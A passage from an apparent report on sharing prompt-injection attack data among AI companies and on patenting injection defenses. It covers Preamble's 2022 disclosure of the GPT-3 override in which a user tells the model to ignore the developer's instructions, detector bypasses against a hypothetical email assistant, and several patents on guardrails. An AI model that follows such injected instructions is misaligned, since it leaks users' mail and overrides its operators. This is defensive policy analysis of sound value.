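The risk of a leak grows with the size of the group. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking the data in a year, independently of the others, a group of six has about a 6% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 100 has about a 63% chance. The PHP embargo, which included close to 100 vendors, ended early after several slips. A large group should share only material that its members could tolerate becoming public.

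Free riding can end an exchange even if no one breaks a rule. Suppose five companies share archives of attack data, and each archive costs $10,000 in staff time to prepare. If each archive saves the other four companies $4,000 each, the total benefit is $16,000, but none of it goes to the company that prepared the archive. Each company does best by taking the other four archives and contributing nothing, and if all five do this, no archives are shared.

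The Cyber Threat Alliance deals with this by requiring members to contribute data, and MITRE gives submitters a chance to become recipients. But if a group only counts contributions, members can meet the requirement by sending useless data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that low-value information burdens recipients. A contribution rule can also shut out a new company that has caught few attacks. The group could let it contribute by running test cases and reporting the results.

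Competitors who meet to exchange data also have to consider antitrust law. Discussing attacks is usually harmless, but the same people could start discussing prices or agree to avoid a particular supplier. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the US government.

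That protection lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. It will expire again on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants the law to limit government pressure on social media companies.

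Daniel told Roll Call that existing participants have mostly carried on, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones. He thinks the law's definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, though he would like Congress to update them. An injection that makes an agent send out private mail probably fits the current definitions better than a jailbreak that only makes a model write something forbidden. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

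Companies may also avoid sharing attack data if doing so exposes them to regulators. For this reason, the FMF recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports. On November 12, the White House task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but EconoTimes describes no new rule or protection.

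Even when the companies agree, their employees may not know what they can tell outsiders. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings weren't about raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the stated problem was the manner of communication with METR, an outside evaluator. Any company that shares attack data should write down which employees may send it, what they may send and to whom. It should also name someone who can answer questions quickly, because an engineer who has just found a serious attack may need to warn another company that day.

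### What the email assistant's company shares

The hypothetical company could form a group with five other makers of email assistants. They would sign an agreement that, like the FMF's agreement, limits the data to defensive uses.

First the company has to remove personal data from the 2,000 messages it caught. Suppose 1,400 contain only the attacker's text and invented details. Another 450 include real names, account numbers or quoted correspondence, which staff replace with made-up equivalents. They then rerun each edited attack, because changing a name can affect whether it works. The company withholds the last 150 because those attacks depend too heavily on real conversations to be disguised. The 2015 law requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat, and privacy laws or customer contracts may require more.

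The company then sorts the material by how much harm a leak would do:

| Material | Label | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of 60 attack patterns and their targets | GREEN | Email providers and makers of agents |
| 120 test cases with invented mailboxes | AMBER | The five companies and their clients |
| 1,850 cleaned messages | AMBER+STRICT | The five companies |
| 32 messages that still get past the detector | RED, later AMBER+STRICT | One named engineer at each of the five companies, later their teams |
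| 150 messages that staff can't disguise | Not shared | Nobody |

The 32 bypasses are first labeled RED because they still work. An engineer who receives one can check whether it fools their own company's assistant but can't show it to colleagues, who would need it to retrain a detector. Once the email assistant's company has limited the harm these messages can do to its own product, it should relabel them AMBER+STRICT. If an engineer finds before then that a message works on their own company's assistant, the email assistant's company should immediately let them share it internally. It doesn't share the detector's threshold and weights, since the other companies can use the messages without them.

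The earlier break-even figures give a rough limit on the leak risk the company can accept. On the cautious estimate, each recipient prevents 30 hijacks a month, so five prevent 1,800 in a year. A leak that raised the home success rate from 5% to 15% would cause 3,000 extra hijacks in the three months before the company could retrain its detector. Sharing would therefore prevent more hijacks than it caused as long as the yearly chance of a leak stayed below 60%. If each of the five recipients had a 1% yearly chance of leaking the data, the overall chance would be about 5%. The company should still aim well below 60%, because a leak would also expose operators outside the group.

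A company that shares an archive of attack messages can make leaks easier to trace by adding a few different invented messages to each recipient's copy. If one of them turns up on a public forum, the company will know whose copy it came from. The company should also ask recipients to report after three months how often new attacks succeed against them. If the archive hasn't lowered anyone's rate, the company can stop sending the messages and work on test cases instead.

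## Patenting a defense

A company that shares attack messages in confidence may still want to sell the methods it uses to stop them. A patent would give it about 20 years of exclusive rights in exchange for a public description of how the methods work. *A Quick Guide to Patent Law and Recent Developments in the Field* (Lampe and Frink, 2025) traces the US system to a clause of the Constitution meant to promote "the progress of science and useful arts". Even with a patent, the company may need someone else's permission to use its own invention, because an older patent may cover part of the same product.

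### From filing to grant

A patent application has two main parts, a description and a set of claims. The description must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The claims are numbered sentences at the end that define what others may not do. A competitor infringes only if its product or method includes every element of at least one claim, or a close equivalent. A patent with an ambitious description can therefore protect very little if its claims are narrow.

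In the US, many inventors start with a provisional application. The patent office doesn't examine it, but it secures a filing date for at most a few hundred dollars in official fees. The inventor then has 12 months to file a full application. The office publishes the full application about 18 months after the first filing, unless the inventor files only in the US and asks the office to wait until it grants the patent. An examiner searches earlier patents, papers and products for anything that makes the invention old or obvious. Most applicants receive at least one rejection and narrow their claims in response.

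Preamble, a small AI security company in Pittsburgh, followed this timetable with a defense against prompt injection. The filing dates below come from the company's second patent on the invention, *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input* (Cefalu, McHugh and Heichman, 2026). The date of the first grant comes from Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time*.

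| Step | Usual timing | Preamble's first patent |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional application | Start | May 4 and 12, 2022 |
| Full application | Within 12 months | May 4, 2023 |
| Publication | About 18 months after the first filing | November 9, 2023 |
| Grant | Often two to three years after the full application | October 15, 2024 |
| Expiry | 20 years after the full application | May 2043, if Preamble pays the renewal fees |

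### Publishing before filing

In Europe, an invention must be new on the day the inventor files for a patent. Anything already public counts against it, including the inventor's own blog post. A developer who explains a defense at a conference the day before filing has usually lost the European patent. In the US, an inventor's own publication doesn't count against an application filed within a year. This rule gives less protection if other people publish variations of the idea before the inventor files.

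A developer can avoid the problem by filing a provisional application on Monday and publishing on Tuesday. Under an international treaty, applications filed in most other countries within 12 months keep Monday's date. But the provisional has to describe everything the developer may later want to claim. If the paper includes an improvement that the provisional left out, the paper will count against a European claim to that improvement. The simplest precaution is to include the whole paper in the provisional.

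Microsoft appears to have followed this order with Spotlighting. In November 2023, the company applied for a patent on marking or encoding outside text and telling the model to ignore any instructions in it. Its researchers published Spotlighting, which works the same way, in March 2024.

Private reports of flaws need similar care. In Europe, an invention can count as public once a single person who is free to discuss it has learned of it. A report that describes only an attack does not disclose a defense, but a finder who also proposes a new fix should apply for a patent before sending the report or get a promise of confidentiality.

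### How Preamble disclosed the attack

Preamble came close to testing that rule. In early May 2022, its staff found that a user could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3 by telling the model to ignore them. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) shows that the company reported this to OpenAI at 4:11 p.m. on May 3 and got a confirmation half an hour later. The company filed its first provisional patent application the next day.

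In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), chief executive Jeremy McHugh says the company kept its exploit methods private because the attack was so simple and effective. The possible harm was small at the time because GPT-3 had no tools or internet access. An attacker could make it mislabel a sentence or write something forbidden, but couldn't make it send email.

Simon Willison named the attack in a post on September 12, 2022. Preamble, whose researchers had posted a preprint on attacks of this kind earlier that month, made its report to OpenAI public ten days later. These publications couldn't harm Preamble's claims to anything it had described in the May filings.

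Preamble could have published everything, including its proposed defense, on May 5 without losing its patent rights, so patent law doesn't explain the four months of silence. The application describing the defense became public only in November 2023, when ChatGPT was nearly a year old and developers were connecting models to the web.

### What Preamble's claims cover

When the first patent was granted, Preamble (2024) announced that it had exclusive rights to conduct or license "mitigation of prompt injection" in AI models that accept text. Read literally, this claim would mean almost every company with a guardrail against hijacking needed Preamble's permission.

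Patent law doesn't let an inventor claim a result by every possible means, and the claims of the second patent, granted on April 28, 2026, are much narrower than the announcement. The main claim describes a system that does all of the following:

1. It sorts the incoming text into trusted and untrusted instructions.
2. It tags both kinds according to their source, using one set of tokens for trusted instructions and another for untrusted ones.
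3. It marks the trusted instructions as ones to obey and the untrusted ones as ones to disregard.
4. It removes the untrusted instructions from what the model receives.
5. The model carries out the trusted instructions.

Many common defenses lack at least one of these elements. OpenAI trains its models to ignore malicious instructions in tool output, but that training alone doesn't remove them. ASIDE only marks data tokens, so it also leaves the instructions in place. A simple detector may delete an attack without tagging the trusted text. The invented email assistant's link rule doesn't sort instructions. On a plain reading, none of these defenses would infringe the main claim, although a court might interpret its terms more broadly.

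The second patent is a continuation, which shares the first patent's description but has its own claims. Those claims can be wider or narrower than the first patent's, so they don't show exactly what Preamble owned in October 2024.

Most of the examples in the description also concern direct injection, not hijacking. In these, the untrusted party is the user, such as someone trying to make a chatbot write a vulgar restaurant review. The claim refers only to a trusted or untrusted "source", so it may cover both.

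Cefalu and colleagues report no attack success rate for their defense. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new, not how well it resists a determined attacker, so customers shouldn't treat a patent as evidence that a guardrail works.

Neither the announcement nor McHugh's retrospective mentions a lawsuit or names a company that has paid for a license. Licenses are often confidential, so Preamble may have sold some. But the company has given no public evidence that the patents have earned money or made a competitor change its product.

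### Other companies' patents

HiddenLayer, a security company in Austin, Texas, has been more active. Its *Advancing the Science of AI Security* reports more than 30 issued patents, though the company also works on other kinds of attack. Patent Leaderboard's *Kwesi Cappel* lists seven patents for one HiddenLayer inventor, with titles that mention leak prevention and personal data protection. One of the seven, HiddenLayer's *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier*, covers a detector that checks prompts for malicious content.

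*GenAI prompt injection classifier training using prompt attack structures* (Yeung, Burns and Cappel, 2026) claims a method of training a prompt injection detector. The method uses a language model to fill a range of attack templates with harmless and malicious text, then trains the detector on the results. In some versions, a jailbroken model writes the malicious text. HiddenLayer obtained an earlier patent on this method five months after applying, so examination can be much faster than usual.

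The table shows how six applications had fared by mid-2026.

| Applicant | Method | Full application filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Tagging instructions by source and removing untrusted ones | October 2024 | Granted April 2026 |
| HiddenLayer | Training a detector on filled-in attack templates | September 2024 | Granted June 2026 |
| HiddenLayer | Using a second model to alter the answer to a malicious prompt | August 2024 | First rejection |
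| Microsoft | Transforming outside text and telling the model to ignore instructions in it | November 2023 | "Final" rejection |
| Intuit | Checking whether the model's answer has the expected structure | April 2024 | "Final" rejection |
| Cisco | Controlling which tasks a model may carry out | October 2024 | First rejection |

After a "final" rejection, the applicant can still appeal or pay for another round of examination. The Daily Upside describes another Microsoft application, on screening malicious inputs to language models. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2025* lists a further patent, number 12,340,000, on detecting prompt injection. A developer who wants to check whether its guardrail infringes a patent has to search well beyond the best-known companies.

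### Why examiners reject software claims

US patents can't cover abstract ideas. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014) that carrying out such an idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. An examiner therefore considers whether a claim describes something a person could do mentally, and if so, whether the rest of the claim adds a real technical improvement.

Microsoft's claims failed this test in March 2026. According to Prosecution Insights' *Preventing Attacks on Generative Models*, the company argued that prompt injection is a problem specific to generative AI and that nobody could carry out its solution mentally. The examiner replied that a person can also read a text, separate its parts and disregard some of the instructions. This comparison misses the point, because the method is meant to help a model make a distinction that people make easily. But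 Microsoft had described the model only in general terms, so its claims included little technical detail to support the argument.

The examiner also found the wording unclear. For example, "execution" of an attack could mean that the model follows a planted instruction or that a computer runs malicious code. But Microsoft overcame the objection that its method was obvious, and the examiner wrote that the claims would be allowable if the company resolved the remaining problems.

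HiddenLayer's application to patent altering answers met a similar objection. The examiner compared the second model's work to an employee deleting social security numbers from a spreadsheet on a supervisor's instructions, according to Prosecution Insights' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Output Obfuscation*. HiddenLayer already had a narrower patent on the same idea, which also required the system to block some attackers' network addresses. The new application dropped that requirement, so it would have covered more competitors.

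The rule still allows some AI patents. In 2025 a patent office appeals panel overturned the rejection of a Google DeepMind application about training a model on new tasks without losing its ability at old ones. The panel accepted that the method improved how the model itself worked. A developer has a better chance of patenting a defense if its claims describe a specific change to how a system processes text or blocks an action.

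Intuit, which makes accounting software, sought to patent a check that treats an answer with the wrong structure as a sign of injection. Prosecution Insights' *Prompt Injection Attack Detection in Responses from Large Language Models* shows that the examiner found this obvious given three earlier filings. One covered checking a model's answers for offensive language, another concerned data storage, and the third described putting a secret phrase in the prompt and raising an alarm if the answer didn't repeat it.

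Two of those three filings were still unpublished when Intuit applied in April 2024, so no search could have found all three beforehand. US law still counts an earlier application against a later one once the earlier one is published. The patent office also rejected Cisco's application as obvious in the first round, according to Prosecution Insights' *Task Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence Based on Prompt Processing Units*.

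### Enforcing a patent on a hidden guardrail

A patent owner needs some evidence of infringement before it can sue, and can demand a competitor's internal documents only once the case is under way. Guardrails usually run on a company's own servers, so an outsider can see that a competitor's agent refused to follow a malicious email but not how the competitor trained the detector. HiddenLayer's patent on training with attack templates would therefore be particularly hard to enforce. A case that goes to trial can also cost millions of dollars.

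Design-level defenses are easier to observe, as Rehberger showed with OpenAI's link check. A company could examine a competitor's assistant the same way, if the terms of use allow it. The defenses best suited to patents are therefore often the ones that would be most useful for other developers to copy.

Patents can also hinder testing. US law has an exception for research, but an appeals court held in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) that the exception doesn't cover work that furthers an institution's business, which for a university includes ordinary research. A US team that rebuilt a patented defense to measure how often attacks succeed against it could therefore infringe. Many European countries allow experiments on a patented invention. Owners rarely sue researchers, since there is little money to recover, but a company's lawyers may advise against the work.

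A company that invented the same defense independently has only limited protection. To qualify in the US, it must have used the defense commercially for at least a year before the other inventor filed or published. If the email assistant's company had quietly used its link rule for eight months when a competitor applied for a patent on the same rule, the company couldn't rely on this protection, even though it had the idea first.

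### The case for patenting

A start-up that sells only a guardrail may need a patent to raise money. Without one, a larger company could copy the product as soon as it became popular. Investors can also count patents more easily than they can judge a detector. HiddenLayer advertises its patents alongside the 50 or more CVE records from its research.

Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist (2020) measured this benefit in *What Is a Patent Worth?*. US applications go to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are more lenient. Start-ups whose first application went to a lenient examiner had 55% higher employment growth and 80% higher sales growth after five years, partly because they found it easier to raise money. The study covers many industries, and higher sales don't mean that anyone's agents became safer. Still, it is good evidence that patents help small companies survive, which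 matters if large AI developers don't build every defense their customers need.

The other argument is that an inventor who can't get a patent may keep the method secret. HiddenLayer's patent shows other developers how the company generates training data, names seven types of injection the detector can distinguish, and describes a quick first check followed by a more detailed one. The company didn't have to publish the detector's weights, its threshold or the finished data set. The patent discloses about as much as a paper on the architecture would.

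The argument is weaker for a defense that would have become public anyway. OpenAI published its link check without needing a patent as an incentive, and academic researchers publish new defenses constantly. A description that appears 18 months after filing may be out of date, because attackers adapt within days. Other developers can learn from it, but they can't use the method without a license until the patent expires. Some companies tell their engineers not to read patents, because a US court can triple the damages for deliberate infringement.

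### Defensive publication

A developer that only wants to keep others from patenting its method can publish it instead. Once the description is public, nobody who files later should get a patent on the same method or an obvious variation. The costs below are rough figures for one US patent and one publication.

| | Patent | Defensive publication |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $15,000–$30,000, plus renewal fees | Nothing to a few hundred dollars |
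| Time to take effect | Usually years, until the grant | The day it appears |
| Can stop others from using the method | Yes, in countries that grant the patent | No |
| Can stop later patents on the method | Yes, once the application is public | Yes |
| Protects against patents filed earlier | No | No |

The publication has to contain enough detail for a skilled reader to build the defense. A blog post with only the line "we check links against an index" would leave competitors free to patent particular ways of doing it. The developer should therefore describe the variations it can think of, including ones it doesn't plan to use. The publication also needs a reliable date and should appear where examiners are likely to look. Technical Disclosure Commons, a free online archive, exists for this purpose.

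An examiner may still overlook the publication. In the US, anyone can send relevant documents to the patent office in the first months after an application becomes public, which costs far less than challenging a patent after it is granted. The office never publishes an abandoned provisional application, so a developer who files one and then loses interest has to publish the method separately for it to count against later applications.

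### The email assistant's link rule

The hypothetical company should publish its link rule instead of patenting it. OpenAI described a very similar check in January 2026, so a broad claim to blocking unfamiliar addresses is no longer new in Europe or the US. The one-year US grace period doesn't help, because it covers an inventor's own publications and this one was OpenAI's. A broad claim might also fail as an abstract idea, because a person could look up an address in a list.

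The company may have added something new, such as a way to recognize when a series of visits to permitted pages spells out a phone number. This would reduce the leak OpenAI acknowledged in its own check, and a claim to the specific technique might succeed. The company could file a provisional patent application one day and publish the next. It would then have a year to decide whether to spend another $15,000 or more on pursuing a full patent.

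A patent would make sense if the company had a buyer for the technique or an investor who insisted on patents. Otherwise it would bring in little money and might discourage the developers the company wants to help. If 20 other operators would each prevent 11 hijacks a month by using the technique, and half of them didn't use it for fear of a lawsuit, there would be 110 more hijacks a month.

For a defensive publication, the company should release its code and describe how it builds the index, compares addresses and handles pages that forward visitors elsewhere. It should also include the known alternatives, such as the limits on repeat visits that Rehberger suggested. If the company publishes on December 7, 2026, it immediately gives up the chance of a European patent on anything new in the paper, but it can still apply for a US patent until December 7, 2027.

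Before adopting any addition, the company should search for others' earlier patents and patent applications. OpenAI or someone else could have applied to patent a link check before describing it in public, and publishing its own version wouldn't protect the company from a resulting patent. The most recent applications won't appear in the first search, so the company should repeat it in 18 months.

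## How patents have affected shared security techniques

No patent is known to have stopped anyone from using a defense against agent hijacking. This is weak evidence that such patents do no harm, because Preamble got its first patent only in October 2024, and a company that drops a feature on its lawyers' advice rarely announces it. The worry that patents will discourage developers from using each other's defenses is an inference from other fields. Two well-documented cases concern forged email and encryption. In both, people hesitated to use the technique even though the patent owners charged users nothing.

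### Sender ID

Anyone can put a false sender address on an email. In 2004 MARID, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, tried to make this forgery harder. Under its plan, the owner of a domain such as example.com would list in DNS the servers allowed to send the domain's mail. Receiving servers would check the list before accepting a message.

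Microsoft backed a version called Sender ID. The group was due to deliver its standard in August 2004. On August 24, Microsoft (2004) disclosed that it had a pending patent application covering the proposal. It offered everyone a royalty-free license, but the contents of the application were still secret.

Open-source developers refused the license. Anyone who receives an open-source program may change it and pass it on, and the next person automatically gets the same rights. The Apache Software Foundation's *DEPLOY* (2004), an open letter dated September 2 from the organization behind the spam filter SpamAssassin, explains why Microsoft's terms didn't fit:

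- Recipients couldn't pass the license on. Anyone who wanted to redistribute the software had to contact Microsoft, which would then learn about its competitors' plans.
- Licensees had to sign a formal agreement, which is impractical when thousands of strangers copy and change a program.
- The license covered only software that complied with the specification, so a developer who improved the method could lose protection.
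- Nobody outside Microsoft could read the pending application, so nobody could tell how much else it might cover.

Apache said it would accept an arrangement in which a nonprofit owned the patents and licensed them openly. Two days later, Debian's *DEPLOY* (2004) gave similar reasons for refusing. Debian, which distributes a free operating system, would have had to remove Sender ID from programs whose authors had already added it. It reported that the maintainers of the mail servers Postfix, Exim and Courier had similar concerns, which mattered because a check on forged mail is of little use if mail servers don't include it.

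### Why the working group closed

The group also disagreed about which address to check. Email has one sender address that servers exchange before the message arrives and others in the headers that the recipient sees, just as a letter can have one return address on the envelope and another on the letterhead. Sender ID checked the header addresses, because forgers use them to fool people. Opponents wanted to check the address exchanged earlier, so that a server could reject a forgery before receiving the whole message.

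In *Re: Shuffle those deck chairs!* (2004), Ted Hardie, the IETF adviser responsible for the group, called the patent dispute a symptom of this disagreement and denied that it had caused the closure. If most participants had wanted to check the headers, he argued, they would have looked for a way around the patent or accepted the license, whose terms seemed to match ones the IETF had accepted before. Instead, he said, opponents of the approach used the patent as a reason to drop it.

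The public record supports him on the closure, but patents were decisive in two earlier steps. Apache and Debian refused Sender ID mainly because of the license, though Apache also complained of haste and unresolved technical concerns. The group's chairs then decided in September to stop work on methods that the patent application might cover. The Register's *MS anti-spam proposal returned to sender* quotes their explanation that participants couldn't describe the claims of an application they couldn't read. According to Virus Bulletin's *IETF rejects sender ID* (2004), the chairs were willing to reconsider if the claims or the license changed.

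The IETF's steering group, the IESG, closed the working group on September 22, 2004. Its notice, *WG Action* (2004), attributes the closure to basic technical disagreements that neither argument nor data had settled, and adds that the need to evaluate licenses had made the technical choice harder. On September 14, Microsoft had identified its patent applications in six jurisdictions, and it expected the patent offices to publish them at about that time. The secrecy was therefore ending when the group closed, but eight days was too short to show whether publication would have helped.

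Hardie was defending a decision he had helped to make, and at least one participant thought the leaders should have settled the patent question months earlier. But later events are consistent with his account. The IETF published Sender ID and its main rival, SPF, as experiments in 2006. Later that year, Microsoft promised not to enforce its patents against anyone who implemented Sender ID. Even so, an IETF review in 2012 found that SPF was widely used and Sender ID was used very little. Either Sender ID was the less attractive design, or Microsoft's promise came after mail operators had already chosen SPF. In both cases, SPF gave users a working defense.

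### The delay over Kyber

Users of encryption had fewer alternatives. In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers for methods that a future quantum computer couldn't break. One entry, Kyber, lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. The French research agency CNRS and the University of Limoges held patents, based on work from 2010, that might cover Kyber. The cryptographer Jintai Ding owned another through his Ohio company, Algo Consulting.

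Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design competing methods, keeps a timeline of the dispute on his website, cr.yp.to. The table combines his timeline with announcements from NIST and CNRS.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 25, 2021 | An internal NIST document lists both sets of patents as possible problems for Kyber |
| March 2, 2022 | An internal draft names Kyber as NIST's choice |
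| April 19, 2022 | NIST attributes its delay to "legal and procedural steps" |
| July 5, 2022 | NIST announces Kyber and signs a license with CNRS and Limoges |
| November 30, 2022 | NIST announces that it has signed Ding's license too, and publishes excerpts from both |
| August 13, 2024 | NIST publishes the finished standard under the name ML-KEM |

The announcement came four months after the draft, though ordinary review may account for some of that time. Nobody had established that the patents covered Kyber. Lyubashevsky and Stehlé, two of its designers, argued that CNRS had contradicted its own claim in an earlier dispute over the patent. NIST licensed the patents because it said it couldn't settle a legal question, and even doubts about patents could affect whether people adopted a method.

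The doubts affected some potential users. In July 2022, a participant in NIST's public discussion wrote that Cisco couldn't use Kyber until it had seen the text of both licenses. This was the writer's prediction, made before asking Cisco's lawyers or executives. Four months after NIST published the excerpts, Hoffman and Celi (2023), in *Patents and post-quantum crypto*, told an IETF meeting that some people were privately very worried and might not be able to implement Kyber, so a free license hadn't reassured everyone. But Google turned on a draft version of Kyber by default in Chrome in April 2024, before the standard was finished.

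NIST could have chosen another method, NTRU. NIST's *Third Round Status Report* found that NTRU would perform acceptably in general use, requiring less than 30% more resources overall than Kyber on ordinary processors. Bernstein (2022) complained that NIST had strengthened the patent owners' position by announcing Kyber before everyone had signed the agreements. But he quoted NIST as saying it "may consider" NTRU if the agreements remained unsigned at the end of 2022. NIST announced the second signature a month before that deadline. Having a usable alternative ready would similarly strengthen a developer's position when negotiating over a patented guardrail.

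### What the Kyber licenses cover

The excerpts NIST published allow any person or organization to implement Kyber anywhere in the world, for profit or not, without paying or notifying the patent owners. The terms also cover implementers' customers, and they avoid several problems Apache found in Microsoft's license. The excerpts mention a payment to Ding's company but omit the amount, and EIP's *The contentious role of intellectual property in cryptographic standardisation* (2026) points out that the public still doesn't know what NIST paid.

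The licenses differ most in how they treat modified versions:

| | Sender ID, 2004 terms | Kyber, Ding's patent | Kyber, French patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty for users | None | None | None |
| Must redistributors contact the owner? | Yes | No | No |
| Modified versions | Not covered if they break the specification | Covered only if NIST makes them part of its standard | Covered if a standards body or government adopts them |

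Bernstein (2025), in *Complaint regarding BCP 79 violations*, objects that Ding's license covers only the exact NIST standard. Another standards body can copy NIST's parameters but loses the license's protection if it changes them. If researchers found a weakness in ML-KEM, a company that corrected it before NIST did could infringe the patent. Bernstein (2023) also complained that the license wouldn't take effect until 2024. The license defines the protected method as a standard that NIST has prescribed, and no finished standard existed for more than 20 months after the signing was announced.

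A third claim comes from the cryptographer Yunlei Zhao, who said in May 2022 that his patents cover Kyber but that he wanted them for "credit (not for economic reasons)". NIST had not commented publicly on this by the time of Bernstein's complaint three years later. Bernstein argues that a remark like Zhao's doesn't prevent an owner from asking for money later. NIST's two licenses don't cover other owners' patents.

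A patent license that covers only the exact standard causes few problems for most users of encryption, because two computers need the same version of ML-KEM to communicate. The same restriction would be a much bigger problem for users of guardrails. An email assistant and a coding agent have different tools, so each needs its own version of a link rule, and their developers have to change the rule when attackers find a gap. A free license for only the published version would not cover those changes.

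### Research on follow-on work

In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, the economists Galasso and Schankerman (2015) use a small model to explain why patents may or may not deter people from building on an invention. Suppose a company has patented a guardrail, and two start-ups could each develop an improvement at a cost of 10 units. The start-ups know whether the improvement is worth 11 units or 18. The patent owner knows only that each value is equally likely, and will license one start-up.

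The owner can ask for 1 unit, which the start-up will always accept, or for 8, which it will accept only if the improvement is worth 18. Asking for 8 brings in 4 units on average, so the owner does that, and half the time nobody develops the improvement.

Without the patent, neither start-up needs permission, but if both invest, each has only a half chance of winning the market and loses money on average. Each therefore sometimes holds back. For an improvement worth *v* that costs *S* to develop, the model gives:

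*probability that at least one start-up develops it = 1 − ((2S − v)/v)²*

Without a patent, the chance that the improvement gets built is 99% if it is worth 18 and 33% if it is worth 11, or 66% on average. The patent reduces that chance to 50%. But if the chance of the higher value were only one in ten, the patent owner would do better to ask for 1 unit, and the improvement would always get built, compared with 40% of the time without a patent. The patent would help by preventing a wasteful race.

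Galasso and Schankerman studied rulings by the US appeals court that hears patent cases. A computer assigns the court's judges at random, and some judges are more inclined than others to strike patents down, so comparing patents that drew different judges works somewhat like an experiment. When the court struck down a patent, later patents cited it about 50% more often on average. The rise began only after two years, which suggests that it came from new inventors entering the field rather than from publicity about the court case.

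The effect varied widely between patents, and for most it was too small to distinguish from zero. It appeared in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. It came entirely from the removal of large firms' patents, which led more small firms to build on the inventions.

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on follow-on work. They linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research and commercial investment. The patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them, so a direct comparison would be misleading. Sampat and Williams corrected for this in two ways, including one based on how lenient each patent examiner was, and both led to the same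 finding.

These results are compatible. Galasso and Schankerman studied patents valuable enough to fight over in an appeals court, and they found no clear effect even for most of those. Sampat and Williams studied a much wider set of patents in a single field.

### How far the research applies to guardrails

Guardrails belong to the field of computers, and several companies own or seek patents on similar methods. Galasso and Schankerman found an effect in this field and expect licensing to fail under these conditions. However, two of the known owners, Preamble and HiddenLayer, are small companies, and the study found no significant effect for patents owned by small or medium-sized firms. Patents held by a large AI developer would be a greater concern, especially if start-ups needed several licenses to sell one product.

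Neither study measured whether companies install a defense, which is what matters most for hijacking. A company can use a patented link rule without applying for a patent of its own, so citation counts would miss it. They would also miss a company that chose a weaker detector to avoid a legal risk. An effect that takes two years to appear is also slow compared with how fast attacks change.

Patents may deter others less here than in other software, because patents on hosted detectors are hard to enforce. The court cases Galasso and Schankerman studied also all predate the *Alice* decision, which made software patent claims easier to reject.

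But patents can worry developers whose work they don't cover. EIP recalls the rumor that elliptic-curve cryptography, an older encryption method, was a "patent minefield". Many of the patents covered particular ways of making it faster, and there were unpatented alternatives. Preamble's broad announcement could similarly worry a developer who never reads its narrower patent claims.

### Standards body rules

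A standards body can demand free licenses before it adopts a technique. Under the IETF's rules, a specification shouldn't require products to support a security technology that has a known patent claim against it unless a royalty-free license is available. The IETF can make exceptions by consensus if there is a very good reason.

Bernstein tested this rule in 2025 by appealing against two IETF drafts that explain how to use ML-KEM in digital certificates and encrypted messages, citing Zhao's claim. The IESG's *Complaint regarding BCP 79 violations in the LAMPS WG* (2025) denied the appeal on May 22. It found that nobody had filed a formal patent disclosure, that the working group had gone ahead despite knowing about the claim, and that the drafts didn't require anyone to support ML-KEM. Four days later, Bernstein took his complaint to another IETF body. He replied that the rule covers "known"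 claims, whether or not anyone has filed a form, and that it would be useless if every specification counted as optional.

He is right about the word "known", but the steering group's reading fits the purpose of the rule, which is to guarantee at least one common method that every product can use. Products can still use certificates and encrypted messages without ML-KEM. Under this reading, the rule protects users less than its wording suggests, because customers can come to expect a technology even if it is officially optional.

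Standards bodies' patent rules would help with only some hijacking defenses. Two companies might need a shared format for labeling which text an agent should trust, and the standards body that wrote it could insist on free patent licenses. Different companies' detectors don't need to work together, so their developers have little reason to go through a standards body. The IETF also requires only its participants to disclose their patents, so the owner of a guardrail patent could avoid disclosing it by not participating.

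### OpenAI's pledge

A patent owner can also promise the public directly that it won't enforce its patents. ISARA, a security company, did this for uses of NIST's standard, but kept the right to enforce its patents against anyone who doesn't make the same promise in return. It also excluded anything not needed to comply with the standard, so its pledge has the same weakness as Ding's license.

In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to "only use our patents defensively", as long as the other party doesn't threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The pledge isn't tied to a standard.

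*OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), by patent lawyers at MBHB, argues that "harm" in the promise could include competing with OpenAI, criticizing it or selling its users an unreliable product. The lawyers add that a statement on a website doesn't bind the company like a contract, that OpenAI can withdraw the promise at any time, and that the promise probably wouldn't bind a buyer of the patents. They found that OpenAI had only 11 granted US patents, so it was giving up little.

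Suppose OpenAI held a patent on its link check (no such patent is known), and the company that sells the invented email assistant used a similar rule. The pledge might work out like this:

| What happens | Does the pledge still protect the company? |
|---|---|
| It sells an assistant that competes with ChatGPT | Probably, but OpenAI could argue that competition is harm |
| It publishes an attack on ChatGPT that still works | Unclear, because criminals could use the attack against OpenAI's users |
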